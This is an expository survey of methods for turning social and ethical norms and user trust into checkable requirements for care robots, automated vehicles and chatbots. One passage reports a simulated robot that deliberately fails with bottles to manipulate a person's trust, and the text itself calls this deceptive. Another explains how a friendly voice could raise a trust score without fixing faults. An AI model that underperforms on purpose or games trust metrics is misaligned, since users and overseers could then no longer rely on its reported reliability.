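Some concerns fit a rule better than a percentage. Someone who lives with a care robot may want it to ask before it calls for outside help, and may not be satisfied if it asks 90% of the time. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, set out a process in five stages for turning such norms into rules that software can check:

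1. Developers list what the robot can sense and do.
2. Users, lawyers, ethicists and others help to write the rules.
3. Software checks the rules for contradictions and other faults.
4. Developers build the rules into the robot.
5. They verify that the robot's design obeys them.

If the developers cannot complete a stage even after going back to earlier ones, they do not deploy the robot. Calinescu and colleagues regard that as a good outcome.

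Their example is a prototype that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. "Respect the user's autonomy" is too abstract for a robot to check, so they replace it with something the robot can detect by listening, namely whether the user agrees to a call for help. Two of the resulting rules are, in plain English:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
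- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Each rule is reasonable, but the robot cannot always obey both. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The first rule requires a call by the end of the third minute, and the second forbids one until the end of the fourth. A model checker, a program that searches every sequence of events a model allows, can find such conflicts.

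A second tool finds a worse fault. The rule forbids the call when the person needs it most, because an unconscious person cannot agree to it. Calinescu and colleagues repair both faults by limiting the ban to people who are responsive and do not agree, and by shortening it to one minute. The robot then needs a new ability to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether anyone answers.

The shorter ban stops the robot from calling for help against a conscious person's wishes only for the first minute. An exception for smoke alarms would also remove the conflict, while protecting the person's refusal for the full four minutes. Software can detect a conflict between rules, but the people who will live with the robot should have a say in which fix to make.

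Calinescu and colleagues also show how the final stage works. In one design, engineers had mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The verification tool produced a sequence of events in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot took five minutes to call for help when the limit was four.

Faults in such rules seem to be common. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) reports nine case studies in which eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds wrote 233 rules for systems such as care robots and drones that detect tree disease. Satisfiability checking found 62 problems, or about one for every four rules. In one example, a robot that helps patients dress must start within ten minutes of a request unless the curtains are open,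 an exception meant to protect privacy. A claustrophobic patient who insists on open curtains might therefore never get dressed.

People who can't program also need to understand the problems the software finds. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an editor that highlights the cause of each problem, and a preliminary study of the editor with eight stakeholders.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that these rules specify how a system should respond to particular conditions but do not set its overall goals. A robot could obey every rule and still be unpleasant to live with. Calinescu and colleagues add that it is difficult to tell when a set of rules is sufficient, so a developer still has to test the robot with people.

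### Safety, trustworthiness, acceptance and comfort

The EU project CERTAIN tries to measure more of the experience of using an automated vehicle. Its framework, described in *Integrating Human-Centred Design Approach Into the Safety Assurance of CCAM Systems* (Hentati and Moldovan, 2026), assesses safety, trustworthiness, acceptance and comfort together. It covers vehicles ranging from those a driver must constantly supervise to driverless delivery pods.

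The framework separates objective safety, such as accident rates, from how safe people feel. It also separates acceptability, people's judgement of a system before they use it, from acceptance, their judgement afterwards. A developer who requires 90% of people to accept a car therefore has to specify whether to ask them before or after the ride.

The project's partners pooled ideas for indicators on a virtual noticeboard, and human factors experts refined them in two meetings. They grouped the indicators under five headings and linked each heading to the four qualities. For example, they linked "automation surprise", when a vehicle does something its driver did not expect, directly to all four, but linked the driver's mental workload directly to safety and only indirectly to the others.

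One of the most useful indicators is the mode confusion rate, the share of events in which the driver is wrong about which mode the vehicle is in. Suppose drivers are wrong in 8 of 200 events, or 4%. In six of those events, the driver thought the car was steering when it was not, which is dangerous. In the other two, the driver thought they had to steer when the car was already doing it, which is much less serious. A requirement should therefore set a separate, stricter limit on the first kind of error. A pleasant display can't easily improve the rate unless it also informs drivers, because testers compare what drivers believe with what the car is doing.

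Hentati and Moldovan do not set thresholds or report results from user tests, so the framework currently covers the first two of the five steps. The project has chosen three situations for trying the indicators: complete journeys, unplanned handovers to the driver, and software updates.

Another problem is that the framework judges a system's trustworthiness partly by whether the driver perceives it as acceptable, so a bad news story could make a reliable car less "trustworthy". Testers can avoid this by reporting the four qualities separately. They should not add them up, because a comfortable seat could then make up for weak brakes.

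### Comparing proof, simulation and people

Developers can test a requirement in several ways and investigate when the results disagree. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, call this corroborative verification and validation. They tried it on a robot that hands an object to a person while the two assemble a table. The robot should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The main requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory.

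| Method | First result | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model, in which software examines every possible sequence | Almost 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% of 100 runs | 87.8% of 500 runs |
| Trials with ten volunteers | 88% of 100 runs | – |

Webster and colleagues traced why the first results disagreed. The formal model left out the possibility of the robot dropping the object. It also let the robot reread its sensors until all the readings were correct, so a sensor error hardly mattered. The simulated robot dropped the object in 20% of runs, but the real one did so in only 3 of 100 separate tests of its grip.

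They then put the failure rates from the trials into the formal model. The robot kept its grip in 98% of runs, noticed the pull in 92.9% of those and located the hand in 96.9%. The software had also crashed in 1 of 500 simulation runs. Multiplying the four success rates gives 0.98 × 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.998, or 88.0%.

The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The formal model gives 88% largely because its inputs came from trials in which 88% of handovers succeeded. Webster and colleagues also tuned the simulator to match those trials, and acknowledge that the close match slightly overstates the simulator's accuracy.

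The disagreements between simulation and tests with real people were more valuable. One requirement was that the robot should hand over the object if the person was ready. The robot met this requirement in all 446 simulated runs that tested it, but failed in 10 of 98 runs with real people. The simulation's check counted a person as ready when the robot's sensors reported that they were. When a volunteer pulled too gently for the robot to detect, the volunteer was ready but the sensors reported otherwise. The check therefore tested whether the robot acted correctly on its sensor readings, and a developer who relied on it would have missed what the volunteers experienced.

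The opposite requirement, that the robot should keep hold of the object if the person is not ready, was not tested with people because every volunteer was ready every time. The robot passed all 53 simulation runs that tested this requirement.

Webster and colleagues conclude that the robot meets the 60% requirement and fails the 95% one. The first conclusion is secure, but the second is less certain because the 100 trials came from only ten people, who had between six and ten successes each. Treating the ten people as the sample gives an interval for the success rate of about 78% to 98%, which includes 95%. A factory that requires 95% should still reject the robot, since nobody has demonstrated that it meets that requirement.

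The volunteers were also unusual in that eight of the ten had experience in robotics. Those eight completed 90% of their handovers, compared with 80% for the other two. That difference could easily be chance, but a factory with few roboticists would want to know whether people without that experience do worse.

The study by Webster and colleagues does not show that the method works for feelings. All eight groups of requirements concern what the robot does, and the researchers note that subjective requirements such as user satisfaction are hard to express in a programming language. A developer could still compare people's feelings with physical limits. The robot's hand had to stay below 250 millimetres per second within 10 centimetres of a person, and it did so in all 90 trials that could be checked. If people flinched anyway, the developer would know that the limit was too high for comfort.

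### Should trust be an acceptance criterion?

The Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI aims to "ensure warfighter trust", partly through tests that include users' feedback (Mezzacappa, 2025). Critics of such goals think a trust score should never decide whether a system is accepted. A developer can make users trust a robot more by giving it a calm voice and a reassuring display, even if it fails as often as before. If a contract demands a minimum trust score, changing the voice may be much cheaper than fixing the robot's faults. The change can also make the robot more dangerous to use, because people who trust a system more tend to check it less.

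There is some evidence that people's trust can be misplaced. Razin and Alexander cite research in which signalling that a system was transparent raised users' trust, whether or not it was. They also cite Tesla, which people trusted most to develop safe autonomous vehicles in early 2022, although its cars accounted for 91% of crashes related to self-driving. The Tesla example is weaker, because a share of crashes means little without knowing how many miles each company's cars drove.

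Tate, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, goes further and argues that trust is too vague to be a requirement. A regulator wants to know whether a car obeys the law, a buyer whether it is worth the price, and an operator when to rely on it. Evidence that satisfies one may be irrelevant to another. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. That may have reassured passengers, but it gave regulators no information about the aircraft.

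Tate also argues that designers cannot "build in" trust, because trust depends on the person as well as the machine. He would aim instead for assured trustworthiness and appropriate reliance. For each group of stakeholders, the developer would state a claim, the evidence for it and the confidence required. "Operators trust the robot" might become "trained operators take over in at least 95% of the cases where the robot needs help", which a tester can check by counting.

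Users still have a place in testing. Tate counts correct use as part of trustworthiness, and he expects developers to need a good deal of trial and error with users to achieve it. Razin, who works at the same institute, and Alexander, of the Pentagon's test office, want testers to measure trust repeatedly and with real operators, but they object to maximising it. Chance and colleagues assess only the system, though they accept that users' trust matters for adoption.

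Ignoring users' concerns risks what Salehi Fathabadi calls "certification theatre", in which a system meets every formal requirement but the requirements do not address what people worry about, such as whether they can understand or challenge the system's decisions.

#### Does calibration answer the objection?

The usual reply is to require calibrated trust instead of high trust. Razin and Alexander make calibration the aim of testing. Salehi Fathabadi similarly proposes to verify that trust responds to genuine evidence and resists superficial signals, instead of checking that it stays above a threshold. If a friendly voice raises users' expectations above what the robot can do, the robot will do worse on a calibration requirement.

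The reply works only if testers measure calibration in enough detail. The delivery robot in the earlier example succeeds 90% of the time in dry weather, 65% in rain and 85% overall. Suppose its developer tries three interfaces, and users predict the success rate with each. The figures are again invented.

| Interface | Predicted in the dry | Predicted in rain | Overall calibration gap | Gap in rain |
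|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75% | 75% | −10 | +10 |
| Friendly voice | 85% | 85% | 0 | +20 |
| Display that warns of rain | 88% | 68% | −1 | +3 |

The friendly voice gives users no information, but it happens to raise their average expectation to the right level, so calibration is perfect overall. It also doubles their overtrust in rain. If the gap between expected and actual success rates had to stay within five points in each kind of weather, the plain interface and the friendly voice would fail and the display would pass. Checking this requirement takes many runs, since even 200 runs in rain leave a margin of error of about 7 points on the success rate alone.

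Calibration also needs a separate performance requirement. If a robot succeeds 40% of the time and its users expect 40%, their trust is perfectly calibrated, but the robot is still too unreliable to buy. Users who predict a system's performance accurately may still use it badly, since stated trust is only weakly related to reliance. Tate's approach addresses this by requiring evidence that people use the system correctly.

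With those additions, calibration answers most of the objection for faults that occur fairly often, but it helps little with rare ones. If a robot injures someone once in a million deliveries, no trial of affordable size will show whether users expect one injury in a million or one in ten million. For such faults, the decision has to be based on evidence about the system, such as the monitors and long operating records that developers use after release.

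Feelings are different, because there is no correct level of fear to calibrate riders against. Fear is unpleasant even in a safe car, so a developer can reasonably require, as a standard of comfort, that 90% of riders feel safe. If a softer voice helps to achieve that, it is a real improvement, provided that it does not make riders ignore warnings. The developer should not, however, use the result as evidence that the car is safe.

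## Modelling trust in formal verification and at run time

A questionnaire or a prediction captures a user's trust at one moment, but trust changes as the system succeeds and fails. If engineers can describe those changes with probabilities, they can add the user to a mathematical model of the system and check requirements about trust in the same way as requirements about braking or battery charge.

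### Trust as a variable in a model

Model checking, which can find conflicts between a care robot's rules, analyses a system described as a set of states and the possible steps between them. Probabilistic model checking gives each step a probability, so the software can also calculate how likely an event is or how much time the system spends in a given state.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) applies the probabilistic model checker PRISM to a robot that measures radiation. The model tracks the robot's route, battery charge and safety mode (patrol, caution or emergency retrieval). The engineers supply numbers such as the probability that the robot strays into a forbidden zone. They could also add a variable for the operator's trust.

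In the smallest such model, which has two states, the operator of the delivery robot either trusts it or distrusts it. A trusting operator becomes distrustful whenever the robot fails, which happens with probability f on each run. A distrustful operator regains trust with probability 0.2 per run, so distrust lasts five runs on average.

Let d be the long-run share of runs that the operator spends in distrust. In the long run, the operator must enter distrust as often as he leaves it:

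(1 − d) × f = d × 0.2, so d = f/(f + 0.2)

The robot failed in 4% of its test runs, which gives a share of time in distrust of 0.04/0.24, or 17%, for the operator. In the field it fails in 15% of runs, which gives 0.15/0.35, or 43%. A requirement that the operator be in distrust at most 20% of the time is therefore met in the test but not in the field. The highest failure rate that satisfies it is 5%.

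The arithmetic is correct, but it uses an invented value of 0.2. If the true value were 0.15, then even at the test failure rate distrust would take up 21% of the time and the robot would fail the requirement too.

A trial of 500 runs would measure the recovery probability only imprecisely. With 4% failures, the operator would be in distrust for only about 83 of those runs, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.09. The long-run share of distrust could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 26%.

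The model's next state also depends only on its current state, so an operator who has just seen a third failure in a week regains trust as easily as one who has seen a single failure in a year. An engineer can add states for "two recent failures" and so on, but each needs its own probabilities, which have to be estimated from the trial.

### A logic for statements about trust

The two-state model uses "trust" only as a label. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) defines it by what one agent, human or machine, believes about another. The paper's logic, PRTL*, is a formal language for writing requirements. It distinguishes competence trust, the belief that the other agent is able to do something, from disposition trust, the belief that it is willing to. An engineer could use it to require that an operator will eventually trust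 a robot, with a probability of at least 0.9, to complete a task.

They illustrate the logic with a game about money. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice gives her money to Bob, he can turn the $15 into $40, then either share it equally or keep it all. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. An opportunist keeps the money, while an investor shares it if he is more than 70% sure that Alice is the kind of person who usually invests. Once she has handed over her money, he is 6/7 (about 86%) sure.

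- Alice's competence trust is 1, because Bob is able to share whatever kind of person he is.
- Her disposition trust is 1/2, because only an investor would share.
- Her belief that he will share is 3/8. She assumes, wrongly, that an investor shares only three times in four, and 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

A single questionnaire item about whether Alice trusts Bob would not distinguish between these three numbers. The distinction could also matter for machines, because an operator may be certain that a robot can climb the steps to a front door but doubt that its software will make it do so.

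The logic can also express beliefs about trust, for example that Bob is at least 70% sure that Alice's trust in him is at least 50%. A robot that adapts to its operator has to reason in roughly this way.

#### Limits on computation

Huang and colleagues prove that this expressive power makes the general checking problem undecidable, which means that no program can answer every question of this kind, however long it runs. This holds even when the question concerns only one agent's beliefs, because beliefs depend on everything the agent has observed, and that history can grow without limit. The two-state model avoids this difficulty because it keeps no history.

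Restricted versions of the problem can be solved. If the requirement covers only a limited number of steps, an algorithm exists, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Long-run requirements can be checked for one agent's trust, under several further restrictions. The only version with a fast algorithm is limited to complete certainty. It could check how likely an operator is to become 100% sure of something, but not whether the operator will become 90% sure.

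In 2019, Huang and colleagues had not yet built a model checker for the logic. The logic also needs numbers as inputs, such as Alice's 1/2 and 3/4, which are assumed in the example. Huang and colleagues suggest that trust sensors could supply these numbers, citing research that uses brain activity and skin conductance. That seems optimistic, since skin conductance is a better sign of stress than of trust.

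### Robots that plan around the user's trust

A robot can also use a model of trust to decide what to do next. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that works with a person to clear three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and pick up the object instead.

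The robot cannot observe trust directly, so it keeps a probability for each level of trust from 1 to 7 and updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does. This kind of model is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

The team earns points for each object and gets nothing when the person steps in. The model assumes that people weigh up the points. If someone believes that the robot will succeed with probability b, the expected score x from leaving it alone is

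x = b × (points for success) + (1 − b) × (points for dropping the object)

and the probability of leaving it alone is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The last two columns below apply this formula to a person who is equally confident about every object.

| Object | Points for success | Points for dropping it | Left alone at 60% confidence | Left alone at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 65% | 71% |
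| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 40% | 80% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 14% | 86% |

A person with modest confidence in the robot will usually let it take a bottle but not the glass. The robot therefore does best to build trust with the bottles first and take the glass last.

To learn how trust changes, Chen and colleagues showed videos of the robot to 222 people online. Before seeing each result, people chose whether to step in, and afterwards they rated their trust. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures. Trust stayed level or dropped slightly when people stepped in.

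#### The experiments

Chen and colleagues then compared this robot with one that ignored trust and went first for the most valuable object, the glass. In an online experiment with 201 people, those working with the trust-aware robot stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, nobody in the trust-aware group stepped in for the can, and the group stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The trust-aware teams also scored significantly more points in both experiments.

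These results show that the order of the objects matters. They are weaker evidence that a robot needs to estimate trust, because a fixed rule to start with whatever is hardest to break would have produced the same order. The experiments did not test such a rule. The robot also succeeded every time, so stepping in was always a mistake and more trust was always better.

Chen and colleagues simulated an unreliable robot. They gave it a 90% chance of dropping the glass, cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points, and allowed it to fail on purpose. The robot first reached for the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person did not intervene, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would be wary enough to take over at the glass.

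Letting the robot take the glass loses 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8), while failing with three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points. By this rough calculation, failing with the bottles is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to step in. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust.

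The simulation supports the case against maximising trust, but deliberate failure is a poor way to calibrate it. People who found out that the failures were staged would have good reason to distrust everything else the robot did, and the failures would distort any record of its reliability. Chen and colleagues chose this method partly because their robot arm could not speak, but a warning light next to the glass might have calibrated trust without deception.

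#### Choosing a route for a car

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, used the same approach to choose routes for an automated car. They fitted their model to 100 people who watched driving videos online, then tested two routes on 22 people in a driving simulator. The trust-based route began with an easy encounter with an oncoming truck and ended with a pedestrian crossing the road, while the other route began with the pedestrian.

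People on the trust-based route took over less often, and their trust was generally higher. But average trust on that route fell at an obstacle and again at the pedestrian, although the car could handle both safely.

A more serious gap in the model is that the data do not show how far trust falls after a failure, which is half of what the two-state model needs. An ethics board's restrictions kept crashes and near-crashes out of the videos, and the planner assumed that the car would handle every situation.

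*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) combines planning and verification by joining a model of hidden trust to requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The robot can then plan its movements to account for both the task and the chance that the person will take over.

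### CRiDiT: comparing two estimates during use

A run-time monitor normally checks only the machine. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) also monitor the user's trust in it. Their prototype, built around a chatbot, estimates how trustworthy the machine is (M) and how much the user trusts it (H), and acts when the two differ by more than a threshold.

#### The two formulas

To calculate M, the prototype divides one unit of belief between three possibilities: the machine is trustworthy, it is untrustworthy, or the evidence does not settle the question. The formula is

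M = (belief + plausibility) ÷ 2

Belief is the share assigned to "trustworthy", and plausibility is that share plus the undecided share. Suppose a piece of good evidence assigns 0.7 to trustworthy, 0.1 to untrustworthy and 0.2 to undecided. Then belief is 0.7, plausibility is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and M is (0.7 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.8. The formula splits the undecided share equally between the other two.

When pieces of evidence conflict, the prototype divides the conflicting belief between the two sides instead of discarding it. This stops a long run of good evidence from masking one serious fault.

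The user's trust is

H = b + a × u

where b is the user's belief that the system is trustworthy, u is the user's uncertainty, and a is the base rate, which determines how much of that uncertainty counts as trust. With b = 0.6, u = 0.26 and a = 0.5, H is 0.73. The prototype infers these values mostly from whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers, which has a weight of about 85%. Ratings of matters such as reliability and predictability make up the rest.

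The gap, H − M, is then 0.73 − 0.8 = −0.07. Ding and colleagues set the threshold at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring, so this gap would count as undertrust in a legal task and as good calibration in the other two.

Neither H nor M is a success rate, so although H − M resembles the calibration gap, the prototype can report overtrust when a count of correct answers would show none.

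#### Fifteen sessions

Fifteen people took part, five for each kind of task. A researcher planted faults in some answers without telling the participants, judged how serious each fault was, and sometimes told the chatbot to correct or explain itself. The prototype logged 144 steps.

In one legal session, H was 0.876 and M was 0.730 when the researcher planted a fault. M then fell to 0.492, which produced the session's largest gap, 0.384 in the direction of overtrust. But the user had not yet seen the faulty answer, and H dropped to 0.650 at the next step. Part of the overtrust was therefore an artefact of updating M before the user could react.

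Many users did not react. H stayed the same after 16 of the 25 events that lowered M. When a warning to check the output appeared but the chatbot's answer stayed the same, H did not change in 21 of 26 cases of apparent overtrust.

#### Three faults in the design

Ding and colleagues set out to learn where the design went wrong, and they report three faults.

The machine's score, M, started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on the general benchmark MMLU, when it should have been based on evidence about the legal, financial or hiring task. Because users' initial trust ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, all fifteen sessions started in "undertrust" before users had typed anything. Ding and colleagues propose using evidence on the kind of task at hand, or reporting no calibration state until enough evidence exists.

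The prototype did not find miscalibration more often where the risk was higher. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold, but it found miscalibration in only 64% of legal steps, compared with 69% in hiring and 82% in finance, because the gaps in legal tasks were generally small enough to outweigh the stricter threshold. It found miscalibration in 72% of all 144 steps, and people would soon learn to ignore alarms that frequent.

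The third fault was that the design called for explanations in response to overtrust. Explanations that added information narrowed the gap in only one of four cases, while corrections narrowed it in all six. Ding and colleagues conclude that the next version should use corrections.

A correction narrowed the gap because the researcher recorded it as good evidence, which raised M. It did not reliably make users more cautious, and in three of the six cases their trust went up. Higher trust is justified if the chatbot has become more reliable, but if it has fixed only one answer and will make the same mistake again, the measured gap has narrowed without any improvement in reliability.

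The prototype's belief shares and thresholds are also provisional. Ding and colleagues chose them during pilots and did not derive the shares from data. The questionnaire that set users' initial trust scored privacy concerns the wrong way round, so more worried users appeared more trusting. Fifteen sessions are too few to show that the prototype improves users' calibration, though they are enough to find faults like these.

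### Do the fitted values hold in the field?

Chen and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging, because a model fitted to data from people watching videos also helped a real robot work with people in the same room. But that test depended only on people being more protective of a glass than of a bottle, and did not check whether the fitted probabilities were right.

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test. Fifty-one people supervised a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors, and reported whenever their trust rose or fell. The researchers fitted a model to each person's first session and used it to predict the second.

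Williams and colleagues sorted people into three groups. About 59% were "ambivalent", with trust that rose and fell at similar speeds. About 33% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8% were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, a shared model had a smaller worst-case error than the individual models. They attribute this to people responding differently in the two sessions, so that a model tailored to one person overfitted that person's first session.

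The sessions were part of the same study and used the same task, with only a short break between them. If a person's values shift that much in so little time, laboratory values are unlikely to hold exactly after months of real work.

The fitted model for the pessimistic group is also odd, because its coefficients imply that trust falls when the robots have recently done better than usual. People in that group may have been reacting to something the model left out.

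Differences between operators matter even when the average is right. Suppose 60% of the delivery robot's operators regain trust with probability 0.25 per run and 40% with probability 0.125, for an average of 0.2. At the test failure rate of 4%, the first group spends 14% of the time in distrust and the second 24%. The overall average is 18%, which meets the 20% requirement, but 40% of operators exceed that limit. A trust requirement should therefore state whether it applies to the average operator or to each one.

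#### Why recovery may be slower in the field

The recovery probability could fall in the field even if operators react exactly as they did in the test. Suppose they regain trust only after seeing a success. In the test, 96% of runs succeed, so a recovery probability of 0.2 per run means about 0.21 per successful run. In the field, 85% succeed, so the recovery probability falls to 0.18 per run, and the predicted share of time in distrust rises from 43% to 46%.

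The operator's freedom to stop using the robot could have a much larger effect. In a trial, a distrustful operator has to keep running the robot to follow the schedule, and the successes that follow can restore trust. In the field, the operator can send a member of staff instead. If distrustful operators use the robot for only one delivery in four, the recovery probability falls to 0.05 per delivery. Operators then distrust the robot 0.04/0.09, or 44%, of the time, even if it fails no more often than it did in the test. If they stop using it altogether, they never see it succeed, so a single failure can end their trust permanently.

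Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard see a tension between formal verification, which needs clear and stable properties, and trust, which is uncertain and changes over time. They suggest analysing this change with temporal logics. A temporal logic can express that trust varies, but it does not provide the rates of change, which determine whether the robot passes.

Developers can still use these models if they report the conditions under which a requirement holds instead of a simple pass. In the two-state model, distrust stays at or below 20% if the recovery probability is at least four times the failure rate. With a 15% failure rate in the field, operators would have to regain trust with a probability of at least 0.6 per run, an assumption that needs evidence.

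The company can then measure both numbers while the system is in use, as it would any other assumption in an assurance case. It first has to decide whether to judge distrust by what operators say or by how often they send staff instead, because the two measures will give different recovery rates.
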